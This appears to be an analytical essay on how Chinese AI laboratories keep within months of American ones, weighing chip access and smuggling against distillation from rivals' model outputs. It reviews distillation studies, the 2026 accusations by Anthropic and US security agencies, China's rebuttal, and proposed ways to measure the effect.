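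On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators asked about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang answered that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

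Senators also pressed Huang on how many chips may have reached China, which McGuire (2026) discusses in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. No firm public figure exists yet. Even a small number of smuggled chips could matter for a single model, since the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would fit in 256 ordinary servers. Training runs have grown since then, and a laboratory that wants to keep up needs a steady supply of chips.

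Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China, by renting them in Southeast Asia or working on them remotely. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 conversation with Florian Brand, Lambert counted this as smuggling in a broad sense and thought it had "massively increased" over the previous six to nine months. Brand had the same impression. Both follow Chinese laboratories closely and had visited some of them that spring, so their impression carries some weight, but neither gave figures.

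Domestic chips are a third source. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese hardware, according to Gul. Brand said people suspected the chips were Huawei's Ascend, but that Meituan had not said which chips it used.

### Whether compute keeps the lag from closing

The strongest evidence that compute matters is that followers run short of it where they are behind. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 was hardly better at such tasks than V3. Agents need this kind of training. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand was so high that customers complained of constant errors.

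Lambert had expected the growing cost of training to widen the gap between open and closed models, but by July he thought the gap was narrowing. He tentatively suggested that Chinese laboratories get more for their money, because their staff and compute are cheaper or their people are better trained. A Moonshot engineer told him that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. This is plausible, because a follower doesn't have to spend money on approaches the leader tried and abandoned. Brand added that Chinese laboratories have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training.

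The shortage may have made Chinese engineers more efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that the engineers had found ways to cut the calculations in the attention mechanism about tenfold because they couldn't just add chips. But this advantage is hard to keep when companies publish their methods. An American laboratory can adopt the same technique and run it on more hardware, as Pilz and colleagues' model predicts.

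The lag formula is consistent with both views. The lag stays steady as long as the follower's share of compute does, and it closes only if the follower gets as much compute as the leader or uses it better. But even permanently halving a follower's chips would add only a little over three months to the lag.

Losing access to new methods would do more damage over time. If a follower six months behind kept growing its compute fourfold a year, but learned no new methods from others and invented none itself, it would be 11 months behind after one year and almost 17 after two. No real laboratory would stop inventing entirely, and DeepSeek has invented a good deal. But the comparison suggests that published methods have done more than smuggled chips to keep followers within months of the frontier.

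## Learning from a rival's outputs: experiments and accusations

When a company sells access to a language model, a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Even if the company guards its weights, publishes nothing about its methods and keeps all its staff, any customer can still collect thousands of examples of what the model does well.

The word used to have a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to all its possible outputs. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, before it picks one. Customers mostly see only the token it picked, so they can't distil in Hinton's sense. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert describes the modern practice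 as a use of synthetic data. It usually goes like this:

1. The follower collects prompts for the ability it wants, such as programming tasks or physics problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get that.
3. It may discard bad answers, for example programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains its own base model to predict the saved text, one token at a time.
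5. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts.

When the follower trains on the saved text, it adjusts its model's weights to make this number as small as possible:

*loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))*

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_1* to *y_n* are the teacher's tokens, and *p* is the probability that the student assigns to each token given everything before it. A token assigned a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the sum, while one assigned 90 per cent adds 0.1. The student therefore learns to write what the teacher would have written. The reasoning is the most valuable part of the saved text, because a student trained only on conclusions gets little practice in reaching them. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers, and Lambert suspects that fear of distillation also led Google to hide Gemini's, which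 users could see at first.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, but a stronger model can still help by inventing problems or grading answers that no program can check.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Stanford's Alpaca made the method famous in March 2023. The team started with 175 human-written tasks, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more with answers, and trained the smallest LLaMA model on the results. OpenAI's fees were less than $500, and training cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the team's students preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

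Results like this helped persuade Sernau that Google had no moat. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues were more sceptical in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), although most of them had just built an imitation model of their own. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. They could collect these without paying for access because users had posted so many online.

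The imitations looked excellent at first. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31 per cent.

| Training on ChatGPT's outputs | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
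|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Both models became worse at answering factual questions after being trained to imitate ChatGPT's general conversation. Training them to imitate only its answers to factual questions closed 36 per cent of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64 per cent for the larger one.

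The models mostly picked up style from the general conversations. Before the training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81 per cent, about as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. In one example, the imitation model answered a question about two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

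Gudibande and colleagues explained that a model gets most of its knowledge from its main training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. They fine-tuned on 150 million tokens, while Meta had trained the larger LLaMA on more than 6,000 times as much text. A better base model helped far more than more imitation data, so they concluded that a company with a large lead in base models had little to fear from imitation.

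That conclusion dates from 2023, when the imitators had weak base models and ChatGPT, the model they were copying, gave short answers. The paper also predicted that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's behaviour. DeepSeek and others later built base models close to the frontier. They could also train on answers containing thousands of tokens of reasoning, which carry much more information about how to solve a problem than ChatGPT's answers did.

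### Small models that learned to reason

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models built from other companies' open weights. It trained each one, without reinforcement learning, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had used to finish R1, about 4.3 billion tokens in all. To test whether a small model could learn as much by itself, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of those examples. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two approaches.

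| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation performed much better and took much less computing. This is probably the best published evidence that distillation can transfer ability as well as style. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, so the student model achieved most of its teacher's score.

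The size of the student matters, though. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone on V3's much larger base model, the AIME score rose to 77.9, higher than the distilled Qwen model's. A laboratory that can train a model of V3's size can therefore develop this kind of reasoning without a teacher. Distillation might save it time and money, but the table doesn't show how much, because nobody distilled R1 into a second model of V3's size.

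One objection to R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, was that V3's web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek addressed this by applying reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1, when the web held no o1-style reasoning to learn from. The resulting model scored 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. That is still a poor score, but it suggests a model can develop long reasoning without having seen a rival's.

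### A weaker model can be a better teacher

R1 shows its reasoning, and its licence allows other developers to train on its outputs, so from January 2025 anyone could get examples of reasoning without using an American model. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to make good training examples. In each, they changed one part of the method, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 questions and answers, and averaged its scores on eight tests.

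| Teacher | Average score after programming examples | Average score after mathematics examples |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ was the best teacher, even though R1 has about 20 times as many parameters and beat it by 8 to 23 per cent on three of the tests. Nobody has established why, but a small student may learn some ways of reasoning more easily than others. The choice of questions also made a large difference, while discarding wrong answers made hardly any. Trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ, the student scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38 per cent for the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

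In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest model was also not necessarily the best teacher for agents. They compared 95 sources of tasks, usually with GLM-4.7, an open model from Z.ai, as the teacher. Depending on the source, a small student model could fix 0 to 32 per cent of the software faults in their test. Training on 100,000 of the best examples roughly doubled a 32-billion-parameter model's average score across seven agent tests, from 22.8 to 44.8.

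If this holds for larger models, an American company could block every Chinese customer and its rivals would still have good teachers. It may well not hold, because these students were small and started far behind all their teachers. A trillion-parameter model that already matches QwQ has little to learn from it and may need a teacher closer to the frontier.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

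| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | almost four-fifths | coding agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1 per cent | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the companies got access through resellers and accounts opened under false pretences, and that it identified them from network addresses, account details and the timing of requests. For example, Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before the resulting model came out, and saw the company switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. DeepSeek had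 Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers.

The details make it hard to believe that Anthropic mistook ordinary customers for rivals. But it published no logs that an outsider could check, and it had a stake in the debate over chip export controls, which it has long supported. Critics of the controls cite Chinese progress as proof that they don't work. Anthropic argued that this progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but didn't estimate how large a part.

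Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare mentions a Google case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to campaigns that use proxy accounts to extract abilities on an industrial scale. According to Axios, he said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He promised to share information about the campaigns with AI companies and to look for ways to punish those responsible, ASIS International reported.

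The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the broadest accusation, in an advisory on Chinese distillation published on 8 September. The three American security agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic accused, and estimate that billions of tokens of text have been extracted since late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and conclude that it makes building a frontier model much quicker and cheaper.

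The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. Scale alone is weak support for this, since even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1 per cent of what DeepSeek used in V3's main training. But the 800,000 examples used to finish training R1 came to only 4.3 billion tokens, so a few billion tokens could be a large share of the post-training data. Distillation might therefore be the core of post-training but not of the whole project.

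### China's reply

China's commerce ministry denied in October, after the sanctions over Google's secrets, that the country's AI rests on theft.

Before the September advisory, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a more detailed rebuttal, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It points out that Stanford and Berkeley also distilled OpenAI's models and nobody called them thieves. It credits Chinese progress to better designs, such as DeepSeek's ways of saving memory, which a company can't learn from a model's answers. It does not deny that the three companies trained on Claude's outputs.

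The centre also accuses the Americans of double standards. In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding company, launched Composer 2, a model it only later admitted was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The case shows that methods and models flow in both directions, but Moonshot had released those weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbids its customers to train competing models and doesn't accept customers in China. The argument about design is stronger, because DeepSeek's papers describe real engineering that didn't come from a chatbot, though a company that does good engineering may also distil a rival's models.

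### Models that came out too late

The agencies name 12 American models that they believe DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them were not yet public when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. For most of the 12 models, the table shows the first version of V3 or R1 released at least four weeks later.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | First V3 or R1 version at least four weeks later |
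|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | revised V3.1, September 2025 |
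| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The obvious explanation is later versions, since DeepSeek kept the V3 name for a year of updates and the agencies may have used "R1 and V3" loosely for all of them. That removes most of the conflict, but it doesn't explain how the distillation could have taken place by mid-2025, when three of the models came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have merged several periods into one list or used "mid-2025" very loosely.

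Even on the generous reading, the list reveals little about the original R1, the model that frightened investors in January 2025. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one or two of their smaller relatives could have contributed to it, and none of these was a reasoning model. DeepSeek may well have learned something about writing or conversation from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored only 9.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, so its answers can't have been the main source of R1's mathematical ability. The list also leaves out o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match. This is surprising, because OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of getting at o1's hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects. But the agencies may have had reasons not to name every model, so the omission doesn't clear DeepSeek.

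A smaller oddity is that the models Moonshot supposedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a licence that lets people build on them, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to use it.

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The timing is tight but possible. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected plenty of data in that time, since MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new model within a day. Training on the data can also be quick, as it was for R1.

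Lambert still thinks any answers Moonshot collected from Fable 5 came too late to matter. In his newsletter post *How distillation is used today*, he argues that copied examples go in near the start of post-training. A developer then has to generate and filter more data, run long reinforcement learning and fix whatever has gone wrong, so new examples that arrive in the last five weeks can do little for the finished model. Fable also isn't needed to explain K3's general ability, because by Epoch AI's scores American models had passed that level in March. Most likely, Moonshot did collect answers from Fable 5 and they had at most a small effect on the first version of K3, though they could help a later version more.

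### How much distillation helps

Lambert doesn't dispute that Chinese laboratories distil. He thinks the practice matters most when a laboratory enters a field where it is weak. If a model can't solve any problems in some area of physics, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, but a few good solutions from a stronger model can get it started. Once the model can solve some of the problems by itself, it improves mostly through its own attempts. As developers spend a growing share of their effort on reinforcement learning, distillation contributes less to the result.

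beren, a blogger who works at the American AI company Zyphra, made a similar case in June 2026. In this type of reinforcement learning a model learns best from text it has written itself, and another model's answers can even get in the way. A laboratory without a teacher could have its model attempt each problem many times, keep the rare successes and train on those, which works but wastes some compute. The harder jobs are building varied problems and graders that the model can't fool, and a rival's answers don't do these for anyone.

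The R1 paper supports part of this. DeepSeek gave R1 its readable style by training it on a few thousand examples from its own R1-Zero model, which people and V3 had rewritten. But the argument from reinforcement learning is incomplete, because a stronger model can also write the problems and grade the answers. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and Anthropic thinks that distillers also use stronger models to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Lambert replies that DeepSeek made so few requests that it was probably running a small experiment, and that the strongest models cost too much to use throughout training.

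The amount of text the companies collected is also uncertain. In February, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, because Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the corresponding stage of training. If the agencies' "billions" means fewer than 100 billion tokens, the average exchange had at most about 6,000 tokens and Lambert's range is too high.

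He called DeepSeek's share negligible. Its 150,000 exchanges were equal to about a fifth of the examples in the set used to finish training R1, which seems more than negligible if they were all good training material. But many had other purposes, such as grading tasks or helping DeepSeek's models avoid topics that Chinese censors dislike.

Companies short of chips can also use a rival's compute by paying for its models' answers. After visiting most of China's leading laboratories, Xu (2026) reported in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* that American laboratories pay experts to write out solutions to difficult problems, while Chinese laboratories have no comparable industry to supply them. Xu expected independent companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, to depend on distillation more than laboratories inside large firms with plenty of their own data. If laboratories distill because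 they lack data, losing access to rivals' outputs would be a temporary setback, since China could build a data industry far more easily than advanced chip-making machines. The September advisory complicates this account by naming Alibaba, one of the large firms.

A student model that only imitates its teacher generally can't surpass it, but one that goes on to reinforcement learning or learns from several teachers with different strengths can. A follower that relies on distillation therefore won't always stay behind, though some people take comfort in the idea that it will. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation inside the company.

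The strengths of Chinese models are consistent with a moderate effect from training on rivals' outputs. These models have come closest to the leaders in coding and agent work, which Moonshot and MiniMax requested from Claude in bulk, and have done worse on very hard mathematics and unpublished tests. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate another model on narrow tasks improved in the same uneven way. However, training for public tests or concentrating on what customers buy would produce the same pattern.

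On current evidence, distillation probably saves followers some months of work in particular areas and a good deal of money on data. The claim that it is the core of the followers' strategy goes well beyond what the agencies have published. Lambert's view is better supported for models built around reinforcement learning, although he and beren are also judging from outside the companies.

### Measuring the effect

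An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would train two copies of an open base model close to the frontier on the same prompts, using answers from Claude or GPT for one copy and from an open Chinese model for the other. Both copies would then get the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy is ahead before that stage and level afterwards, Lambert is right that the choice of teacher hardly matters in the end. A third copy with no teacher would show how much it helps to start from another model's answers. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on V3 was cheap, so an American laboratory could afford to run the experiment with its own models' outputs, though using the newest models would cost more.

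The companies already hold other useful data. Anthropic could publish how many tokens each account received, on which dates and for which abilities, without the customers' text. Outsiders could then check whether the abilities MiniMax targeted improved more in its next model than those it did not. MiniMax knows how much of the collected text it trained on and could disclose the amount.

A crackdown that works would also provide a test. The three agencies want American companies to block suspected distillers and to alter the answers they receive so that they are worth less. If access really dries up, one can compare laboratories that relied on it with others that did not:

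*effect = (change in lag of the distillers) − (change in lag of the others)*

If the first group's lag grew from five months to eight while the second group's grew from six to seven, the loss of access would account for two months. Subtracting the second group's increase removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as tighter chip controls. The comparison requires a second group that really did without American outputs, and so far nobody outside the laboratories can say who belongs in it.
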